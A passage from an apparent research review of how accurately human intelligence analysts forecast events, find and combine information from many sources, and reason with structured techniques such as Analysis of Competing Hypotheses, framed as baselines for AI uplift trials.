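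The difficulty ratings leave open how hard the forecasts were. Experts labelled 55% of them "harder", but they did so after the fact, when hindsight can make a surprise look obvious. Tetlock and Mellers asked, "Harder than what?" They imagined a question asking whether China and Japan would have a deadly clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without one, a rater may call the question easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer. They also objected that the Brier score penalises a false alarm and a missed war equally, though no government would consider them equally bad.

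Mandel and Barnes replied with a larger sample in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They extracted 3,622 forecasts and translated the verbal probabilities of 2,013 of them into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Two results bear on whether easy questions explained the accuracy. The "key judgments", the conclusions at the front of a report, were as accurate as the other forecasts. Forecasts made with near-certainty (5% or less, or 95% or more) discriminated less well than the others, though they should have discriminated best if easy questions had driven the result.

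This makes it less likely that the result came from a large number of easy questions. But an analyst's certainty is a poor measure of how easy a question is, because people can be sure about hard questions and unsure about easy ones. Nobody gave the same questions to well-read outsiders when the analysts made their forecasts, which would be needed to find out how much the analysts' skill added. The Mandel and Barnes data are public and list each forecast's probability, outcome, rated difficulty and score. The listed variables don't include the questions themselves, so an outsider can recalculate the scores but can't attempt the forecasts.

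The larger study also left a much higher share of its forecasts unscored, because the language in 1,609 of them, or 44%, was too vague. Mandel and Barnes reported that forecasting skill would still be well above guesswork if all of these were treated as 50% forecasts.

Mandel and Irwin later reviewed the whole Canadian programme and found that the forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not the analysts had attached numbers. Their new analysis found that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of terms such as "likely". The figure of 0.074 therefore measures the accuracy of the probabilities the analysts had in mind, and the officials who read the finished reports probably inferred less accurate ones.

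These publications all describe one country's analysts and use overlapping data, so they do not independently confirm each other. An earlier government report by Mandel, Barnes and Richards, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, covers 1,422 of the Canadian forecasts, and the 2021 review reused data from the previous phases.

### Experts who did worse

Until the Canadian study, the best-known evidence on political forecasting was discouraging. It came from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reported on predictions he had collected from political experts over years. The experts beat undergraduates, but the more sophisticated statistical models beat even the best experts by a wide margin. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the experts were persistently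 overconfident, and people forecasting outside their own field did no worse than the specialists. The best group's forecasts explained only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

Tetlock's experts and the Canadian analysts forecast under different conditions, so their results don't show that government analysts are nearly four times as good as academics. Tetlock's experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more, and they answered anonymously, with nothing at stake. The Canadian analysts forecast months ahead and had to justify themselves to their bosses. Tetlock and Mellers accepted that the older study hadn't shown that analysts were hopelessly miscalibrated. They added that neither the Canadian study nor their own later work had shown that analysts were typically well calibrated.

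### What the tournament changed

That later work came out of the IARPA forecasting tournament, in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013, and 199 questions. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 2,246 of them started the first year.

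The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Teams shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, the 60 original "superforecasters", into five elite teams.

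Mellers and colleagues used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The table halves their second-year figures to match the scale used here. This conversion is exact for questions with two possible answers, and most of their questions had two.

| Second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
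| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training and teamwork improved accuracy in both years. It is less clear why the superforecasters did better, because the researchers picked them for past success. They were talented and had skilled teammates, but they also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their results did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year success had been luck.

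The time left before a question closed had an effect as large as any of these. In the last week, untrained people working alone scored 0.130, about the same as superforecasters in the first week. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the person was forecasting. Tetlock and Mellers compared similar time frames and found that the tournament's best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts. This suggests that skilled outsiders could match the Canadian result, though the two groups answered different questions.

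The Canadians were underconfident, but Moore and colleagues found that the volunteers were overconfident by about 3 percentage points. The study covered 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. Training and teamwork together reduced the overconfidence to 1 point. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the volunteers regularly saw their own scores.

An unlikely event could make even the trained teams score badly. In September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. Good forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the halved scale, worse than the 0.66 for untrained individuals. In a test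 with only a few questions, one such event could reverse the ranking of two groups.

### American reports against a prediction market

American agencies have run a more direct comparison, between their own reports and a classified prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The agencies' market used points instead of money and had several hundred regular participants.

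*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used 99 questions based on passages from 41 respected reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. For instance, a warning about violence between two groups might become a question about whether a clash would kill at least 100 people in a week before a given date. Market participants traded on the questions. Five experienced analysts, who took no part in the market, read the reports and wrote down the probability that the report implied for each question.

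The market was more accurate. Its average absolute error was 0.302, against 0.416 for the reports. Both groups expected too much to happen, as the number of events in each range of probabilities shows:

| Probability given | Reports: events that happened | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
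| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who knew that rate and forecast 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. The reports must have scored worse, because their average error was 0.416 and the average of squared errors can't be smaller than the square of the average error, $0.416^2 = 0.173$. On this test, respected American reports had a negative skill score, while the Canadian reports had a skill score of 0.69.

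Much of that gap may come from the method. The American figure measures what five readers understood from the reports, and they often disagreed. At least two of them answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their answers were at least 50 points apart. The readers' own opinions may also have influenced their answers. An analyst's reading of a report leaned the same way as her personal view 61% of the time, when 50% would indicate no influence. Stastny and Lehner considered this effect small, but Mandel disagreed, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a research consultancy's review. Mandel found that the readers who forecast well themselves also extracted the most accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Some correlation is expected, since both numbers concern the same events.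 But if a report's score depends this heavily on who reads it, the score partly measures the reader.

The market also had fresher information, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead shrank as the delay grew, from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for the longest, so fresher information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the readers adjusted a report's forecast for recent news, the forecast's error fell only to 0.394.

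Hard questions may also explain some of the poor calibration. Stastny and Lehner found the questions particularly challenging. They noted that calibration was far worse than in other studies of analysts, but had no firm explanation. It was worse even than in the earlier study by Lehner and colleagues, which also relied on readers to infer probabilities.

After reading a report, readers moved their own estimates away from its conclusion 37 times, and they became more accurate in 32 of those cases. It seems that a report's facts and reasoning can be useful even to someone who rejects its conclusion. Across all the questions, however, reading the reports didn't significantly improve readers' accuracy.

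### Did outsiders beat analysts with secrets?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in the IARPA tournament had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The claim spread widely, often as proof that superforecasters beat the CIA. Tetlock and Mellers repeated a version of it in their commentary.

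The closest thing to published evidence is a comparison by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014 and had probabilities from both the Good Judgment Project's volunteers and the analysts' classified market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. They are executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, so they have an interest in the result, but they still rejected the popular version of it. The method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. Ignatius could not have been relying on the full comparison, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had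 closed when his column appeared.

The disagreement is about what produced the 34.7%. The winning method took each volunteer's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with a good record, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market with few traders. According to technicalities and colleagues, the volunteers also had a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. On that reading, much of the advantage came from the method of combining forecasts, and would be weak evidence on whether outsiders know more than analysts.

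Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results, which favours methods that did well by chance. They answered that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler add that a superforecaster-only market the following year was about as accurate as the winning method, which is the closest they can come to comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

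It is also unclear how much the analysts' market drew on expertise or secret information. One reader of the Arb review pointed out that participants chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original, that a crowd without clearances can beat a thinly traded market of people who have them if the crowd's forecasts are pooled well. A fair comparison of the forecasters themselves would give both groups the same questions and deadlines, pool their forecasts the same way, and have the analysts work on their own subjects.

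### Do careful reports forecast better?

*The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) tested whether careful work leads to accurate forecasts. If it reliably did, agencies could grade reports instead of waiting for outcomes. The study used reports from a mandatory four-week course for Dutch military analysts, in which trainees wrote about real security issues using only open sources. Of 248 archived reports, 105 contained a forecast that the researchers could check.

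Two raters graded the reports on seven of the nine American analytic standards, for up to three points each. They left the correctness of the judgment out of the grade, so that accuracy wouldn't count on both sides of the comparison. The average grade was 8.2 out of 21. The researchers then converted each verbal probability to a number and searched news archives for the outcome.

Reports with higher grades had lower Brier scores, though the correlation was modest (−0.36). The relationship was clearer for forecasts that favored one outcome. About four in five of these were right, and the right ones came from noticeably more rigorous reports than the wrong ones. Another 25 forecasts amounted to "50-50", and those reports had lower grades than the successful ones. Only 28% of the events in these forecasts happened, so many of the trainees seem to have avoided a judgment even though the evidence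 wasn't evenly balanced.

The Brier score had no detectable relationship with the grades for describing sources, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives, or showing relevance to the customer. The first three are central to analysts' training. The trainees were generally weak at describing sources, though, so the study couldn't have detected much benefit from doing it well. The raters might also have known some of the outcomes from the news when they graded the reports. As it stands, the result supports using grades as a rough check on a large group of reports, but not as a substitute for scoring forecasts.

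The trainees' average Brier score was 0.185. The published breakdown into variance, discrimination and calibration adds up to 0.16, so the average is safer to use than its parts. About 30% of the events happened, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, which gives the trainees a skill score of only 0.12. Compared with the Canadians, they had less experience, less knowledge of their subjects, no secret sources and no manager to hold them accountable for mistakes. Any of these, or differences in the questions, could explain the gap between the two groups.

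### Where there is no record

Accuracy scores are public for only a small share of working intelligence analysts. The Canadian scores come from one government, and the detailed ones from a single regional division. The American scores are based on what readers inferred from samples of reports. No comparable figures appear to be public for the British, French, German, Israeli or Australian services, and certainly none are for the Russian or Chinese ones. Manger and van der Weide give some of the reasons. Publishing scores would show adversaries how well a service can predict and which subjects it follows, and would invite criticism at home.

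The record is also old. The CIA reviewed its estimates on the Soviet Union for 1950 to 1957, but the large scored collections start in 2005. The American reports end in May 2014, and the larger Canadian study came out in 2017, so none of these figures covers working analysts after 2017. The Dutch reports are more recent, but trainees wrote them.

These studies leave out some kinds of judgment. Nobody scored the explanations and conditional forecasts that made up about 40% of the judgments in the Canadian reports. An analyst who works out which group bombed a bridge is explaining a past event, so records of forecasting accuracy don't cover her work. Very few of the scored Canadian forecasts extended more than a year ahead. Forecasts of rare disasters are almost impossible to score from any of these collections, because an agency may face only one or two such disasters in a decade. Every study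 started from judgments analysts had already written down, so none measured whether the analysts had found the relevant facts.

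## How well people find and combine information from many sources

A forecasting score doesn't show whether an analyst saw the report that mattered. To name the railway bomber, she has to find report 12 among the 50, decide whether to trust it, and connect the militant it lists with the man who rented the van. Finding, judging and combining information are separate abilities, and the few studies that measured them suggest that people are much better at some than at others.

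### Finding the documents

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) measured how well a legal team defending a large corporate lawsuit could find relevant documents among just under 40,000, or about 350,000 pages. The team used STAIRS, an IBM system that searched for words and combinations of words. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. They revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers had said they needed for the defence.

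Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain some, and had the lawyers judge the sampled documents without knowing where they came from. Other relevant documents may have been outside the sampled parts, so the figures are upper limits on recall, the share of relevant documents found.

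Recall averaged 20% across the 40 scored requests and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one search reached the 75% that the lawyers believed they had achieved every time. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, averaged 79%.

The lawyers saw only what the searches returned, and most of that was useful, so they had no sign that they were missing anything. They were very good at recognising a relevant document, and when Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again, their verdicts hardly changed. But they struggled to guess the words that other people had used. The team searched for "accident", but employees who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A device that the lawyers knew by one name turned up under four others. Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours searching for these other names, and stopped only because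 they ran out of time.

Narrowing a search made things worse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a searcher thinks of a certain word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. The search then finds that document with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If the searcher also requires a second word, with chances of 50% and 60%, the probability falls to

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 13\%$$

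The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent. Searchers had little choice but to narrow their searches, because a single common word could return more than 10,000 documents.

One objection is that the searchers were at fault, not the system, since some combination of words would have found almost anything. Blair and Maron compared this to selling someone a combination lock and leaving them to work out the combination. The dispute matters less for a human baseline, because the 20% describes people and a tool together. Salton (1986), who had reported more favourable experiments with text searching, considered STAIRS typical of the systems then in use but thought better weighting of search terms might have improved it. Modern search engines can match related meanings as well as exact words, so the figure is unlikely to be the same today. In an uplift trial, the control arm's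 search tool could affect recall as much as the choice of participants.

Blair and Maron counted documents, whereas an analyst needs facts, and the same fact may appear many times. If ten reports mention the missing van and a search has a 20% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

This is optimistic, because a search that leaves out an unusual word misses every report that uses it. Only report 12 ties the customer to the militant group, and the chance of finding it is still 20%. Low recall is most harmful when only one document contains an essential link.

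### How professional analysts searched

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, investigate the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket soon after lift-off in June 1996. The analysts had to give a short spoken briefing on when and why it exploded and what the immediate effects were. They had related knowledge, but none had been following the rocket programme.

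The researchers gave the analysts about 2,000 articles and a keyword search tool like the ones they used at work. About 60% of the articles dealt directly with the accident, and most of the others gave useful context. Nine of the 2,000 were especially informative. The analysts thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded every search and every article opened. The researchers left two people out of the results. One had investigated a different satellite failure, and the other wouldn't finish without a printer because he normally compared documents on paper.

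The remaining eight all narrowed their searches until the list looked manageable, which left them with between 22 and 419 articles. They used titles and dates to choose which articles to open. Each opened between 4 and 29 articles, relied heavily on no more than four, and missed some of the nine best articles without realising it.

Patterson and colleagues compared the four analysts who relied on at least one of the nine with the four who relied on none. They also checked each briefing against 20 items about the accident:

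| Average per analyst | Relied on none of the best articles | Relied on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 32 | 78 |
| Articles read | 7 | 22 |
| Best articles read, out of 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Items stated accurately, out of 20 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Items stated inaccurately | 1.5 | 0 |
| Items left out | 9.5 | 9 |

(The paper gives averages of 11 accurate items and 6.75 omissions for the more thorough group, but its individual scores average 9 for both.)

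The thorough analysts made no false statements, but they left out almost as much as the others. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since the researchers had asked for a short briefing. Counting only correct facts would have hidden most of the difference between the two groups.

Patterson and colleagues concluded that persistence was the best explanation, after considering nine alternatives. The groups had nearly the same average experience, at 11 and 10.5 years. But the study had only eight people, grouped afterwards by which articles they had relied on, so it can't show that making an analyst read for longer would make her more accurate. One of the quick readers also made no false statements.

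The deadline doesn't fully explain why people stopped early, because sessions lasted three to four hours and nobody spent more than 96 minutes on the analysis. One analyst stopped after seven articles and explained, "It doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions." He was judging from the titles of articles he hadn't opened. His briefing contained three false statements, the most of anyone.

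### Judging which sources to trust

Some of the false statements came from assumptions that are usually safe. One analyst said that insurance would cover the satellites on board the rocket. Insurers often cover a rocket's cargo, but these satellites were uninsured, and none of the articles the analyst opened had said they were insured.

Other errors came from the articles themselves. Two analysts read conflicting explanations of why the rocket had swivelled abnormally. One gave no sign of noticing the conflict and repeated the wrong explanation. The other noticed it and chose the right explanation because its article was published later, came from a more authoritative source and wasn't a translation. But he remarked that the wrong explanation "sounds good", and he overlooked an article he had already opened that would have confirmed his choice.

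Out-of-date reports were the hardest to catch. Just after the explosion, a scientist said that the satellite programme was finished. Within months its managers had decided to rebuild all four satellites, but the analyst who had stopped after seven articles never saw that news and reported that the programme had ended. Checking a claim against a second independent source can expose a bad assumption or a reporter's mistake, but it doesn't help with this problem, because two old reports can agree and both be out of date.

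The analysts knew how to check sources. They described printing documents and highlighting each theme to see which claims had independent support. Under time pressure they cut this short or skipped it, and they said they did the same at work. Nearly all of them forgot where a fact had come from, lost count of how many sources supported it, or treated several accounts from one source as confirmation of each other.

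Patterson and colleagues saw expertise in how the analysts used dates, wording and a publication's reputation to resolve conflicting information, and doubted that novices or undergraduates would have it. There is less evidence that expertise helps people find information. When one of the lawyers in the STAIRS study repeated five of the paralegals' searches, average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using students instead of analysts in a trial might therefore distort a test of judging sources more than a test of finding them, though neither study directly compared analysts with students.

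### When more information helps

Studies of how people combine information usually give them the facts rather than having them search. The example best known among intelligence analysts is an experiment with eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races from the horses' past performance. Slovic described it in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to finance researchers, and Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book published by the CIA, brought it to analysts' attention.

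Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he most wanted to know. He then predicted each of 40 real past races four times, with the names removed, using his 5 preferred facts first, then 10, 20 and 40. Each time he also stated how confident he was.

Average accuracy stayed the same as the handicappers got more information. Three got worse, two got better and three didn't change, but all eight grew more confident. With five facts, they picked the winner 15–20% of the time, according to ASPI, an Australian think tank, and their confidence roughly matched that. With 40, they were clearly overconfident. When they judged the same race twice, their rankings also changed more if they had more information, according to a passage from the talk reproduced in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers*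 (2020).

Other professions show a similar pattern. Heuer describes an experiment in which 32 psychologists read a man's case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about his personality after each one. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely improved. People also misjudge which information they use. Stock analysts who predicted the prices of 50 shares thought they had weighed many factors, but a simple statistical model of their predictions described their method better than they could. Researchers who want to know which sources shaped a judgment should therefore record what people open and copy, as Patterson and colleagues did, rather than rely on their later accounts.

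Heuer, writing for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, thought these results would apply to intelligence analysts, with some margin for error, because most of the participants were experts doing realistic work in their own fields. But the racing experiment had only eight participants, and its design made extra information look less useful than it often is. The handicappers began with the five facts they considered most important, so the facts they received later were ones they considered less important.

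The quick readers in the rocket study, by contrast, had not yet found the best articles. The two results are compatible because Heuer's claim applies to an experienced analyst who already has the minimum information needed for an informed judgment, and an analyst who hasn't read report 12 lacks that information.

Heuer also argued that the value of a new report depends on what it changes. In the bridge case, a fuller description of the white van would make the analyst more confident without making her more accurate. An extra factor of minor importance, such as the weather that night, would usually do the same. A report that the rental firm had recorded the wrong customer would help, because it corrects a fact her answer depends on. Evidence that group A's claims of responsibility are nearly always false would also help, because it changes how she should read everything else. Heuer thought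 most incoming reports were the less useful kind. His argument is an interpretation of the experiments, which didn't compare the different kinds of information directly.

Heuer also distinguished analysis that depends mainly on data from analysis that depends mainly on the analyst's assumptions. Analysts broadly agree on what to count and how to weigh it when assessing whether an army division is ready for combat, so their accuracy depends mostly on having complete and correct data. Explaining a sudden political crisis from one early report depends almost entirely on the analyst's idea of how that country works. Heuer therefore disliked the popular comparison of intelligence to a mosaic that becomes clear once enough pieces are in place. He wrote that on hard questions, analysts tend to form a picture first and then choose the pieces that fit.

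In an aggregation task, every missing piece matters. If the bridge case needs reports 7, 23, 41 and 12, and an analyst has an independent 80% chance of finding and understanding each, she completes the chain only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). If each chance rises to 90%, she completes it 66% of the time. A tool that makes reading slightly more complete could therefore produce a large gain on an aggregation task and none on an inference task where the reader already has the key facts.

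### Two famous demonstrations

People often cite two American exercises from the Cold War as proof of how much a small group can learn from public sources. In the summer of 1951, the CIA paid a team at Yale University to describe the United States' own armed forces using only unclassified printed material. Kent recalls in *The Yale Report* that a historian supervised 15 trained researchers from history and six other departments, including classics and biology. A few had worked in naval intelligence during the war. They produced 627 pages in about ten weeks, using 99 person-weeks of labour.

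The exercise became famous for two percentages that measure different things. Kent skimmed the conclusions and guessed that the report was about 90% correct, which is an estimate of precision. President Truman then told reporters that 95% of the country's secret information was already in print. That is a claim about recall, and Kent's account includes no calculation to support it. Much later, an official with access to the true figure checked one of the report's most sensitive estimates and found it was wrong. The team could have avoided the error, but it had missed two published facts.

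The CIA also commissioned outside specialists to write an imaginary Soviet estimate of US intentions, using the Yale findings. Kent called the result a disappointment. Collecting published facts had gone much better than inferring intentions from them, though this isn't a controlled comparison because the people and the question were both different.

The Nth Country Experiment, run from 1964 to 1967 at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested whether a country with modest resources could design a nuclear weapon from open literature. According to the National Security Archive (2025), three young physicists with recent doctorates took part, though usually only two worked on it at a time. They had published sources and unclassified computing help, and they took about three years instead of the planned one. The laboratory assessed their design on paper and considered it workable.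 The task required original design work as well as gathering facts, so it is only partly a test of aggregation.

The organisers took unusual care to prevent contamination. The physicists had to avoid classified material, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that a committee member's expression couldn't reveal that they were on the right track.

Each exercise shows that at least one group could do the work under those conditions, but not how often similar groups would succeed. Even if only one team in ten were capable of it, a single attempt would succeed 10% of the time, so one success is compatible with a very low success rate. The participants also weren't a random sample. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, a senior weapons designer at the laboratory suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American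 physics PhDs. Neither exercise had a second group with different tools or less time, so they can't show what caused the success.

### Planted plots as answer keys

To measure average performance, researchers need many people to attempt the same problem with a known answer, such as finding facts planted in a set of documents. The best-known examples come from the VAST Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2006 for people who build visual tools for data analysis. Organisers write a fictional plot, such as a planned attack or a kidnapping, and spread the clues across invented news stories, messages or travel records. They add irrelevant material and false leads, and withhold the solution until the contest ends.

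The method lets researchers control which skill they test. They can put each link in a separate document to test combining, plant contradictory reports to test judgment, or word a vital clue in unexpected terms to test searching.

Contest results don't provide a human baseline. The entrants are volunteers who work in teams over weeks or months with their own software, and the judges also assess the software. Solutions and winning entries from past years are online, so a language model may have learned the answers in training, and a trial of AI assistance would need a new plot.

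The size of the collection also affects which ability a test measures. Anyone with two hours can at least skim 50 reports, so a set that small mostly tests how well people judge and combine information. Real searches can be far larger. One analyst told Patterson and colleagues that he once had 24 hours to report on a country none of his colleagues had been following. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and he could scan about 15,000 in a day. Blair and Maron warned that recall falls as collections grow, and blamed earlier optimism about text searching on experiments with fewer than 760 documents.

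Using a real event whose facts later became clear, as in the rocket study, is more realistic than inventing a plot. The articles contain genuine mistakes, rumours and corrections, and an official inquiry had established the cause. However, participants may remember the event, and a language model almost certainly has information about it from training.

### A much thinner record than for forecasting

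Researchers have scored thousands of forecasts by working intelligence analysts. But the most detailed public evidence on how well such analysts find and combine information is a study of eight people investigating one accident. The other two studies, of lawyers and handicappers, tested people in other fields, and all three predate language models by many years.

Cost explains much of the imbalance. The correct answer to a forecasting question becomes known without extra work once the deadline passes. Measuring what searchers missed requires someone to review the documents they didn't retrieve. For 40 legal requests, that took Blair and Maron, with six support staff, six months and almost half a million dollars. Planting facts for searchers to find avoids most of that expense, but there appears to be no published average for how many planted facts a professional analyst finds with today's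 search tools.

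## How well analysts draw conclusions from evidence, with and without structured techniques

An analyst who has found every relevant report about the bridge bombing can still name the wrong group. She may give a weak clue too much weight, hold on to her first idea, or state probabilities that contradict each other. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, Western governments turned to *structured analytic techniques*, procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. A 2004 US law required agencies to use them. If the techniques work, an uplift trial should probably require them in its control arm, because analysts working without them would be a weaker baseline than necessary.

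### Biases measured in analysts

Suppose militants hold 60 hostages. One rescue plan will save exactly 20 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 60 and otherwise saves nobody. Because of a framing effect, people tend to prefer the first plan when told that "20 will be saved" and the second when told that under the first "40 will die", although both phrases describe the same outcome.

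Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 risky choices, worded as gains and as losses, to intelligence agents, college students and older adults. The wording swayed the agents more than the students, and the agents were also more confident in their decisions. College-educated adults fell about midway between the two, according to the British Psychological Society. Reyna and colleagues had predicted this pattern, theorizing that people with more experience rely more on the gist of a choice, such as "some people live" against "perhaps nobody lives", and less on the exact numbers. A 2026 replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found such effects even when every option was fully spelled out, so incomplete wording doesn't fully explain them.

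The result is only weak evidence that agents are bad at analysis, because choosing a rescue plan is a different task from working out who bombed a bridge. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) also argues that the same reliance on gist is associated with healthier and more adaptive outcomes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a control arm of experienced professionals will be less biased than one of students.

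In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 trainees at Canada's military intelligence school eight problems about strangers who belonged to either group A or group B. The trainees knew that the groups were the same size, how common some attribute (such as smoking) was in each, and whether the stranger had it. Their probabilities for A and B should have totalled 100%, but on average they totalled 91%. Only 53% of trainees always chose the group they had just rated more probable. Trainees on the senior course weren't detectably more accurate than those on the junior one.

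Mandel then taught them to replace percentages with counts of people. A standard medical problem shows why this helps. About 1% of women aged 40 who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is therefore

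$$\frac{8}{8+95} \approx 8\%$$

In an older study that Mandel cites, 95 out of 100 physicians gave an answer roughly ten times too high.

After the lesson, the trainees' two probabilities totalled 99% on average, and 83% of the trainees chose consistently on all eight problems. Mandel had no comparison group that took both tests without the lesson, so practice may account for some of the improvement. He also didn't test the trainees again later, though other studies have found that people retain this method for weeks or months.

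Analysts can also misjudge evidence by giving a report more weight because they read it first or last. Whitesmith (2019) tested whether the best-known structured technique, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), reduced these order effects in an intelligence scenario. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that ACH reduced neither order effects nor confirmation bias in Whitesmith's test.

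*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is the error that ACH's inventor most wanted to prevent, but whether analysts deserve their reputation for it is unclear. In the Netherlands, 62 intelligence analysts and officer cadets took a test at a training course, before the training began. They judged four short cases, each with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. In the first case, people who counted only supporting evidence would pick hypothesis A, and people who considered contrary evidence would pick B. The second case distinguished people who weighed both kinds of evidence from those who counted only contrary evidence. The last two cases differed in how credible the evidence was, so people who took credibility into account would change their answer between them.

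| Evidence counted | Share of participants | Of these, changed their answer when credibility changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting and contrary | 66% | 98% |
| Only supporting | 19% | 73% |
| Only contrary | 15% | 33% |

So most of them avoided this form of confirmation bias without help from ACH. Participants who counted only contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes, were the worst at noticing credibility. But the test didn't require participants to look for evidence or decide what it meant, and people can favour a preferred hypothesis at both stages.

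A group of 161 staff and students at a British university also answered the first case, and 57% of them picked the answer that ignores contrary evidence, compared with 19% of the Dutch participants. The groups differed in much more than their jobs. On a three-question test of resisting a tempting wrong answer, the Dutch group averaged 2.3 correct and the university group 0.5. A trial that uses students as stand-ins for analysts might therefore set its baseline too low on this kind of task. The substitution would have made little difference on another measure, because both groups' probabilities added up to totals that missed 100% by similar amounts.

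### How ACH works

Heuer developed ACH at the CIA. It has eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
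5. Add up the negative ratings in each column, and provisionally favour the hypothesis with the least against it.
6. Check whether a different reading of a few critical items would change the conclusion.
7. Report the conclusions, including how likely each hypothesis is.
8. Name future events that would show whether the conclusion is right.

The fifth step is the controversial one. Here is an invented matrix for the bridge case:

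| Evidence | Group B did it | Group A did it |
|---|---|---|
| The device resembles group B's | +2 | 0 |
| A member of group B rented the van | +2 | 0 |
| Group B had threatened the railway | +2 | 0 |
| A witness saw a member of group B at the bridge | +2 | 0 |
| Group B had announced a ceasefire | −2 | 0 |
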